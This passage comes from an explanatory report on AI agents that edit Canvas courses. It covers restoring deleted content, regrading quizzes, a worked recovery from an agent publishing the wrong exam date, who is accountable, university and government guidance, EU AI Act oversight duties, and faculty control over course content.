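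| The agent deleted a quiz that students had taken | Undelete the quiz and its linked assignment | Without the assignment, the submissions don't come back |
| The agent changed the Syllabus area | Paste in a saved copy | The undelete tool doesn't restore this text |
| The agent changed a date or point value | Enter the old value again | Someone must have recorded it |

Page history is the most dependable of these. Instructure's *How do I view the history of a page in a course?* explains that it lists the date, time and author of each change, and adds the name of anyone who restores a version. If an agent builds tabs and hover cards, their code may not be restored properly. A syllabus has this history only if it is an ordinary page. Utah State University's *Restore Deleted Content in Canvas* warns that syllabus content can't be restored.

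Recovery with the undelete tool is less certain. The University of Alberta's *Recovering Deleted Content on Canvas* calls it a "best effort" recovery that Canvas doesn't officially support, and it doesn't cover item banks or individual discussion replies. The University of Manchester's *Restoring deleted content in Canvas* says published items generally return unpublished and outside their module, but the University of Michigan's *Restore or Undelete Items (Announcements, Assignments, Quizzes, etc.) in Canvas Courses* says they return to their original published state. The tool may have changed between the two accounts, so a teacher should check each item after restoring it. Tufts University's *How do I Restore items I have deleted from my Canvas site?* advises restoring a quiz's assignment as well as the quiz.

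A course export made before the agent starts work fills many of the gaps, since it contains the old text and dates. But it doesn't contain students' work, and importing it straight into the live course can create duplicates or overwrite later corrections. Cal State Fullerton's *How do I undelete or restore an activity* similarly warns that an assignment copied back from the Beta site gets a new number and loses its submissions and grades. It is safer to import the export into an empty course and copy the old wording or date into the live course by hand.

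Software can also define how to undo a change before making it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a tutorial for programmers, pairs an agent's operation for saving a document with one that deletes it. In a course, the operation for undoing a deadline change would restore the old deadline. As with approved changes, it should first check that nobody has edited the deadline since.

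### Quizzes that students have already answered

If an agent marks the wrong answer as correct, grades may still be wrong after the answer key is fixed. When a teacher changes the correct answer in Canvas's older quiz tool, the regrading options let them accept both answers, accept only the corrected one, give everyone full credit or leave existing grades alone.

According to Instructure's *What options can I use to regrade a quiz in a course?*, regrading works only for multiple-choice, multiple-answer and true/false questions that aren't linked to a question bank. Adding or deleting an answer choice disables regrading for that question, so an agent that does this while fixing the answer key could remove the easiest remedy. If the agent changes a question's point value, the quiz's total changes but students' grades don't.

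New Quizzes, the newer tool, can regrade after a change in points. Instructure's *How do I regrade a quiz question in New Quizzes?* notes that regrading covers only completed submissions and excludes essays and file uploads. It also warns that accepting only the corrected answer may lower some students' scores. The teacher may prefer to accept both answers, so that students who chose the corrected one gain marks and nobody loses any.

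Students who are partway through the quiz don't see the correction, according to Chico State's *Editing Canvas Quizzes After Students Begin*, so they need separate attention. A student who started at 10:00 may answer a faulty question that a student who starts at 10:30 never gets.

### What can't be undone

Some effects are out of reach of any restore button:

- Students have read a message or notification. The teacher can send a correction, but some will read only the first message.
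- Students have worked to a wrong deadline. They may have handed in a rushed essay or skipped another class to finish it.
- Students have seen an answer key or exam question. Hiding it again doesn't make the exam fair, so the teacher has to replace the question.
- Somebody has seen another person's private information.
- Students have changed plans outside the course, for example by swapping a shift at work or buying a train ticket.

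### A wrong exam date, from 9:00 to the next day

On Monday 30 November 2026, a teacher asks an outside agent to publish the details of her online exam, which is on Wednesday 9 December. The agent takes the date from last year's page. She approves the batch of changes, and at 9:00 the agent publishes the exam date as Wednesday 2 December, two days away, and sends an announcement to all 180 students. At 14:00 the teacher reads an email from a student asking whether the date is right.

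1. **14:00: stop the agent.** She ends the job in the program that runs it, because closing the chat window may not stop an agent on a remote server. With Canvas's own Agent, she can simply refresh the page, though the changes it has already made stay. She also saves a copy of the faulty page and announcement.
2. **14:05: revoke its access.** She withdraws the agent's authorisation in Canvas. Changing her password may not cancel a token. If she can't withdraw it herself, an administrator can switch off the agent's developer key and note what was switched off and when, as MOREnet advised after the May breach. For Canvas's own Agent, the administrator would use the setting in Instructure's *How do I enable and disable the IgniteAI Agent as an admin?*, but one wrong date is a poor reason to take the Agent away from everybody.
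3. **14:10: post a short warning.** "The exam is NOT this Wednesday. I'll confirm the details by 15:00." Students are still making plans around the wrong date, so this shouldn't wait for the investigation.
4. **14:15: find every affected item.** The agent's log lists five writes in the 9:00 job: the exam page, the quiz's opening and closing times, separate times for six students with extra time, a calendar event and the announcement. A search for "2 December" might have found the page and the announcement but missed the quiz settings.
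5. **14:30: restore.** She takes the quiz times from the log and enters them again, starting with the six students, and corrects the calendar. A colleague added a list of permitted calculators to the exam page at 11:00, so restoring the 8:59 version would delete it. She edits the date by hand instead. Then she checks the course in Student View.
6. **14:50: tell students.** She sends the correction to all 180 through the same channel as the mistake. It gives both the wrong date and the right one, and explains how to ask for help. She corrects the original announcement but leaves it up, since students who received it by email may come back to look for it.
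7. **By the next morning: grant relief.** Some students will have dropped other work to revise. She gives everyone two more days for the lab report due that night and asks her colleagues to be flexible. Page views could show who opened the exam page, but not necessarily who read the announcement by email, so she doesn't ask for proof. A student who gave up a paid shift may need an individual arrangement.
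8. **The same day: decide about a privacy notice.** The log shows that the agent read the six students' extra time, which it was allowed to do under the university's contract. The announcement named nobody, so the wrong date alone doesn't call for a notice. If it had listed the six, their classmates would have learned about their accommodations, and she should have called the university's privacy officer at once. Under the GDPR, an institution normally has 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In the United States, the answer depends on state law and contracts.

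She then saves the log and adds a check to the agent's software that compares exam dates with the university's timetable. If the published date had been a week too late instead of too early, some students could have missed the exam, and she would have needed a second sitting with new questions.

### Does good reversal make approval unnecessary?

There is a reasonable case for letting an agent make small edits without asking. A teacher can restore an old version of a page in under a minute, and asking her to approve a correction to "recieve" only adds to approval fatigue. The case is convincing for unpublished pages, as long as she reviews them before publishing.

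Restoring an earlier version is much less effective for live pages because the harm depends on how long the mistake stays up. Suppose an agent puts the wrong room number on a page that 12 students open each hour. After five hours, 60 students have the wrong room. Restoring the page takes less than a minute, but it doesn't correct the number for anyone who already wrote it down. It also doesn't help with mistakes that nobody notices, such as an extension that disappears from one student's calendar.

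The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it needs prior approval. Changing "now" to "not" replaces one letter and can reverse an instruction, while reformatting a whole reading list may affect nobody. An agent can reasonably edit a live page without prior approval if a mistake wouldn't change what students do and Canvas keeps the previous version. Changes to dates, points, instructions and messages don't meet these conditions, even when they involve a single character.

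## Who sets the rules and who answers for the result

The teacher approved the change that published the wrong exam date, and then she had to correct it. But she didn't design the approval screen, and she may have had no say in whether agents could publish exam dates. It is fairest to hold people responsible for the decisions they made.

| Who | What they decide | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
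| Vendor | What the agent can do, what the approval screen shows and what the log keeps | An agent that does something the teacher didn't approve |
| Institution | Which agents staff may use, how much those agents can change and who gets training | Giving an agent access that nobody could realistically supervise |
| Department | Who may change template courses and shared exams, and who checks them | A mistake that reaches every section |
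| Teacher | Whether to use an agent for a job, and whether to approve each change | Approving a mistake she had the time and information to catch |

Suppose an approval screen shows one new sentence for the syllabus. The teacher accepts it, and the agent also deletes a link. She never approved the deletion, so the vendor has a fault to fix. If the screen had shown the deletion clearly, she should have caught it. But if the deletion was one of 120 changes that the university expected her to approve in one morning, most of the blame belongs to the university.

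A student who missed a deadline because of an agent's mistake shouldn't have to wait while the university works out what went wrong. She didn't choose the agent and can't see its log. The teacher should give her an extension right away. If the teacher refuses, she needs to be able to appeal to the university, which awards the credit and can overrule the teacher.

### Who switches an agent on

The institution first decides whether to buy Canvas's top tier, the only one that includes Canvas's own agent. An administrator then has to enable the agent and set permissions for the roles that will use it. According to Instructure's *Announcing IgniteAI Agent availability for admins*, the company started with administrators so that institutions could decide how to configure access before teachers got it.

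Institutions have made different choices about the Agent. Valparaiso University's *Canvas Pilots* lists it among the features the university tried in 2026. CU Boulder left it out of its trial and afterwards kept only the AI features covered by its existing licence, which teachers can enable one course at a time. Ohio University's *IgniteAI features in Canvas* says these features can be enabled for the institution, for an account within it or for a single course. A department with its own account may therefore have some control, if the central administrators allow it.

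In Campus Technology's *AI and Our Next Conversations in Higher Education* (2026), Ryan Lufkin explains that schools can use tools from Microsoft, Google or others, instead of Instructure's own agent, to do tasks in Canvas. Those tools don't come with the approval screen in Instructure's agent, so an institution has to find out what each product shows a teacher before it acts.

### What three universities tell their staff

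In June 2026 the University of Kansas issued an advisory, *AI Agents: What You Need to Know*, that covers any AI system that can reach university networks, view a user's screen or act for the user. It recommends Microsoft Copilot Studio, which the university licenses. Under the advisory, the IT department reviews custom agents, and staff should give an agent only the access it needs, watch it closely while it runs and stop it if it starts making unintended changes.

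Kansas also tells staff not to let agents control active sessions in "critical university platforms", including clinical, HR, finance and research systems. The list doesn't name the LMS, Canvas, but it could still count as critical because "including" leaves room for other systems and the advisory mentions changed grades among the risks. Kansas wants units to go through a documented review before they start automated grading or advising. It is unclear from the advisory whether a teacher may use an approved agent to fix a course page.

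The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated in August 2026 and still marked as an early release, treats an agent's actions as the user's own. Staff must not let an agent do anything they aren't authorised to do themselves, and they shouldn't process university information through personal AI accounts. Before using an agent, they work through seven questions:

1. Has the university approved the tool for this kind of work?
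2. What data will the agent be able to reach?
3. Does it need that much access?
4. Could the task involve confidential information?
5. What could go wrong if the agent misunderstands?
6. Will a person review important actions before they happen?
7. Can someone review the agent's activity afterwards?

This is a good checklist because it makes the user think about access before writing a prompt. The teacher who had been ill and wanted to move her deadlines would discover at the second question that the agent could see three students' extensions. At the fourth, she would have to find out whether the university had explicitly approved the tool for student records. At the fifth, she might think of the deadlines that had already passed.

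Under the sixth question, Vermont requires human oversight for "high-impact actions such as data changes, external communications" and changes to systems, but it doesn't define a data change. Moving a deadline surely counts, but correcting a spelling mistake on a page also changes data, and a teacher asked to approve every such correction would soon stop reading the requests. The university could clarify the rule by listing a few examples from courses.

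The University of Iowa's *Awareness of Agentic AI* mainly warns about agents that do students' coursework. Iowa says these tools ask students for their login credentials, and that sharing those credentials violates the university's acceptable use policy. It adds that an instructor who gave such a tool access would expose student records protected by FERPA.

Iowa acknowledges that agents have positive uses but doesn't say which are acceptable in a teacher's own course. For example, an agent can get in without the teacher's password by working in her browser or using an access token, and she could reasonably conclude that the rule covers both methods or neither.

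The table applies each university's guidance to three jobs.

| Job | Kansas | Vermont | Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved agent corrects a course page | Probably allowed, if the teacher watches it | Allowed with minimum access; may need review first | Not addressed |
| A browser agent on a personal account moves deadlines | Against the advice to use approved tools | Against the rule on personal accounts | Unclear, but the agent may expose student records |
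| An approved agent enters grades | Needs a documented review before the unit starts | Needs explicit approval for student records and a person's review | Not addressed, apart from the warning about records |

The universities are vaguest about the everyday edits that agents are sold to make, and their clearest rules cover jobs that few careful teachers would attempt. Missouri's policy on access tokens is narrower but easier to apply, because it specifies who can have a token and who approves it. A university could combine the two approaches in a one-page list that sorts common course changes into those an agent may make freely, those that need approval and those that are prohibited.

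### State and federal guidance for American schools

American school districts usually decide which tools teachers use, and state agencies advise them. The California Department of Education's *Release of California Artificial Intelligence in Education Guidance* (2026) announced guidance for the state's public schools, which a working group had prepared under a state law.

The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and Individualized Education Programs* (2026) reminds districts that they are still legally responsible for the individual plans of students with disabilities when staff use AI. It tells them to review their AI policies to avoid violating those students' rights. The letter concerns how schools develop the plans, but the same reasoning applies to carrying them out. If a plan gives a student extra time and an agent removes it from the LMS, the district is still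 responsible.

The federal government influences schools mainly through money. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Education told grant recipients in a letter that they could spend federal funds on AI if they followed existing rules. According to K-12 Dive's summary, the letter's principles are that AI projects should be led by educators, ethical, accessible, transparent and compliant with privacy law.

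The U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) took effect on 13 May. It lets the department favour AI projects in competitive grants by inviting applications that meet the priority, giving them extra points or accepting no others. One listed purpose is to reduce "time-intensive administrative tasks", which could easily cover an agent that updates courses. Other purposes include training teachers to use AI responsibly.

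More than 300 parties commented on the proposal. One asked for compulsory documentation when AI contributes to important decisions such as grading, and many wanted stronger safeguards for student data. The department replied that existing law and grant rules covered much of this, and that states and local authorities were best placed to decide how to keep students safe. John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, stresses that the priority is "not a regulation, a mandate, or a new program" (Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*). The priority doesn't require anyone to approve an agent's changes, so any such rule has to come from the state, the district or the school.

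### England's standards for suppliers

England's Department for Education puts more of the responsibility on companies. Its *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, are mainly for developers and suppliers. A supplier that works directly with schools is responsible for ensuring its product meets the standards, even where a company further up the supply chain has to do the work. For example, a school can hold an LMS vendor to the standards even if the vendor built its agent on another company's model.

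The standards' headings range from security, privacy and testing to newer subjects such as manipulation and students' emotional development. Schools can use the headings as a list of questions for vendors. It is less clear how binding the standards are, because they describe what products "should meet", whereas the minister Olivia Bailey told Parliament in a written answer, *Schools* (2026), that they set out safeguards developers "must meet". The standards also help little with a browser agent that a teacher downloads herself, because its maker may have no dealings with schools.

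The Department for Education also publishes training for staff. *Interacting with generative AI in education* (2025) covers how to use the tools and why staff should check the tools' output. *Safe use of generative AI in education* (2025), which the department recommends for everyone, covers safeguarding, data and intellectual property. The department updated both in May 2026.

Some suppliers publicly accept responsibility. Oak National Academy, a public body that makes teaching materials for English schools, writes that accountability for its AI lesson assistant, Aila, "sits with us" (Oak National Academy's *AI in education*). This is compatible with Vermont's rule, because Oak answers for how Aila is built and monitored, while Vermont holds its staff responsible for what they let an agent do. A school needs both commitments, since an agent can move the wrong deadline even when the product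 is safe, and teachers can't repair a faulty product however careful they are.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, and Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. In education, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of these:

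- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
- assessing the level of education that someone should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Editing a course isn't listed as a high-risk use, so an agent that only repairs links or rewrites pages usually falls outside the high-risk rules, even if it does the job badly. That changes if the agent starts to judge students. The classifications below are an interpretation of the text, since no court has ruled on such an agent.

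| What the agent is for | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting pages and repairing links | No | It doesn't assess anyone |
| Moving a deadline for the whole class | No | The new date doesn't depend on how students perform |
| Setting up a rule the teacher wrote, such as extra exercises for scores below 60% | Unclear | The teacher chose the measure and the consequence, but the result still steers learning |
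| Choosing each student's next exercises from quiz results | Probably | It evaluates learning and uses the result to steer it |
| Proposing marks for essays | Probably | It evaluates learning outcomes |

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether an AI system is classified as high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*. It is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. A vendor therefore can't exempt an essay-marking agent from the rules by having a teacher confirm each mark.

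The Act exempts systems on the list that don't materially influence decisions. The exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, checks for unusual patterns in past decisions, and preparation for an assessment. For example, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's completed grading could qualify. But a system that profiles people, by using their data to evaluate things such as their performance or interests, is never exempt.

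Agents may have particular trouble qualifying for the exemptions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would deny them to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". The guidelines would also deny the exemption for preparatory work to a system that recommends a specific outcome. If the Commission keeps this wording, a vendor couldn't easily argue that its agent only does preparatory work for a decision about a student. But the guidelines are a draft from May 2026, and even the final version will be the Commission's interpretation, not law.

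The provider, usually the vendor, makes the first assessment. If it decides that a system on the list is exempt, it has to document why and register the system. A university should ask to see that document. It should also keep to the purpose the vendor describes, because under Article 25 an institution that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. An IT department that connects a page-editing agent to the gradebook and has it mark essays could take on those duties without realising.

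### What the Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. An approval screen that shows only "Update 40 items?" would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

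Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. For a course, that is normally the school or university, not the individual teacher. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. The deployer can decide how to organise its own staff, but it must carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies.

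Each of those conditions rules out a common arrangement. A teaching assistant may understand the agent well but have no authority to reject a change the professor wants, while a lecturer may have that authority but no training. Someone with both still lacks support if the university gives her no time to check the agent's changes. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that organisations often present an organisation chart as proof of oversight, which isn't enough.

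None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new date covers education.

Under a separate duty that starts sooner, providers of systems that generate text must mark that text as AI-made in a form that software can read. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Help with standard editing is exempt, so a corrected comma shouldn't need a mark, but a new page might. Students may not see the mark, so a teacher who wants them to know that text is AI-made still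 has to add a note.

### Whether teachers have the training to be the safeguard

Almost all of these rules depend on a teacher who can tell when an agent has made a mistake. Yet in Instructure's July 2026 survey, 45% of K-12 educators and 41% of those in higher education reported no formal training in AI. In a department of 20 lecturers, that would mean about eight with no formal training and perhaps two with training they considered comprehensive.

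Educators weren't confident either, averaging 2.53 on a five-point scale in K-12 and 2.60 in higher education, according to Instructure (2026). They asked for hands-on training, clear policies from their institutions and continuing professional development. The gaps in the universities' guidance therefore concern teachers as well as lawyers.

The survey has limits. Instructure, which ran it, sells both an LMS and an agent and presents the results as support for its own approach to AI. The announcement doesn't give the number of educators among the 1,125 respondents. The questions were also about AI in general rather than agents that change course materials. Teachers with no formal training may have taught themselves very well, and training in writing prompts wouldn't teach them how to check 120 due dates.

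Even so, the figures are a problem for any institution that names the teacher as its main safeguard. If she has had no training, her approval is weak evidence that a change is right, and in Europe she might not meet Article 26's conditions for overseeing a high-risk system. The institution could require a short practical test before giving anyone write access. The teacher would review an agent's proposed changes to a copy of a course, and would have to find and undo the wrong ones. Teachers who haven't passed could still use a read-only agent.

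Ohio State University's *Agentic AI in Higher Education* (2025) recommends that institutions set clear guidelines, provide continuing training and review both regularly. Training is not enough on its own, since the physicians who had 20 hours of it still followed bad advice. Institutions should therefore also limit what the agent can change.

### Does delegation free teachers or weaken teaching?

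Supporters argue that agents take over the clerical work of running a course and leave more time for students. In Instructure's *What we're hearing*, a product manager who talked with faculty and administrators reports that they are spending less time on tedious, manual work. One example is Amanda Marbury, the biology teacher who used the Agent when her textbook changed.

An agent plausibly saves time on a job like hers, but the product manager was describing conversations with existing users rather than timing anyone, and people who gave up on the Agent are less likely to appear in such an account. Nobody checked whether Marbury or anyone else then spent more time with students. CU Boulder's small trial of other AI features in Canvas found no meaningful improvement in the faculty's experience, so the benefit is not certain.

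The critics mainly argue that tedious work can still be part of teaching. The James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching*, by the Duke University student Zev van Zanten, uses rubrics as its example. Writing one is slow, but it makes the teacher decide what students should learn and how she will recognise it. If software writes the rubric and does the basic grading, she has less influence over the standard and a weaker idea of whether her students meet it. Van Zanten also suspects that some of a teacher's judgement can't be put into words, in which case no agent could learn it from her materials.

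He would happily give an agent the administrative requirements that he thinks waste a lot of professors' time and do little for students. His article is weaker on what Canvas's product does. It lists grading among the tasks that professors can delegate to the Agent, although Instructure says the Agent won't change grades in the Gradebook. His evidence comes from earlier disappointments, such as mass online courses and the pursuit of test scores, not from courses where teachers have used agents.

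AI Productivity's *Canvas Launches IgniteAI Agent for Faculty, Deliberately Blocks AI Grading* reports that Jason Gulya, a professor at Berkeley College, worries about the relationship between teachers and students and fears a "dead classroom" in which computers end up teaching other computers. This could happen gradually, as a teacher's agent writes the discussion question, a student's agent answers it, and the teacher's agent sums up the replies. Zach Pendleton, Instructure's chief architect, shares part of the concern and argues that faculty who use AI grading to avoid giving feedback teach students to go straight to the AI.

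The same article describes the risk that administrators will see how much work an agent does and respond with larger classes or more courses. Suppose an agent saves a lecturer two hours a week over a 15-week term, or 30 hours in total. If her university then gives her another section of 25 students, and each student writes four essays that take 20 minutes apiece to mark, the marking alone takes about 33 hours. That is more time than the agent saved, so she has less time than before to check the agent's work.

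The article cites no university that has done this, but the prediction is the critics' most testable claim. A university could record teaching loads, class sizes and hours spent with students before it introduces an agent and again a year later. It could also promise not to raise teaching loads during the trial, to see whether teachers spend the time the agent saves them on students.

Both sides make more sense when the task is specific. Moving seven deadlines by a week takes almost no teaching judgement once the teacher has settled the difficult cases, while choosing exam questions takes a great deal. Building a module falls in between, because an agent that puts the reading before the discussion has made a small decision about how students learn. A teacher can make that decision herself by writing the outline and letting the agent fill in the pages. If she only approves an outline the agent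 wrote, she may accept an order she would not have chosen.

### Faculty claims to control course content

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) thinks the people who teach should control these decisions. Its *From the Editor* refers to the faculty's "primary responsibility" for the curriculum and says universities often wrongly leave faculty senates and unions out of decisions about technology. The AAUP's 2025 report, quoted in Academe Blog's *Don't Believe the AI Hype* (2025), argues that technology sold as a single solution for every educational problem doesn't improve results and often does harm.

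The report draws on a survey of 500 AAUP members at nearly 200 campuses, according to Insight Into Academia's *AAUP Report Urges Faculty Oversight in AI Adoption Across Higher Education*. The survey is decent evidence that many active members feel ignored, but it doesn't represent all faculty. The AAUP has an interest in more faculty control, just as Instructure has an interest in selling agents. The committee finished its report in May 2025, before Canvas's agent existed, so the report can't show what agents have done to courses.

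The AAUP's claim is strongest for course content, because faculty know why a reading is in week three and an administrator who has an agent standardise 50 courses probably doesn't. The claim is weaker for access and security, where one teacher's token can expose other people's records. Ohio State's article argues that institutions should plan and lead the use of agents, but warns that instructors could lose their say in teaching decisions without proper governance. The two positions are compatible if the university decides which agents can connect and the faculty decide what those agents may change.

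Faculty can make that division enforceable. AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) recommends putting its proposals into faculty handbooks and collective agreements, which are harder to ignore than a guidance page. A useful clause would forbid using an agent to change a course's readings, objectives, assessments or grading weights without the consent of the person teaching it. The clause should also cover template courses.
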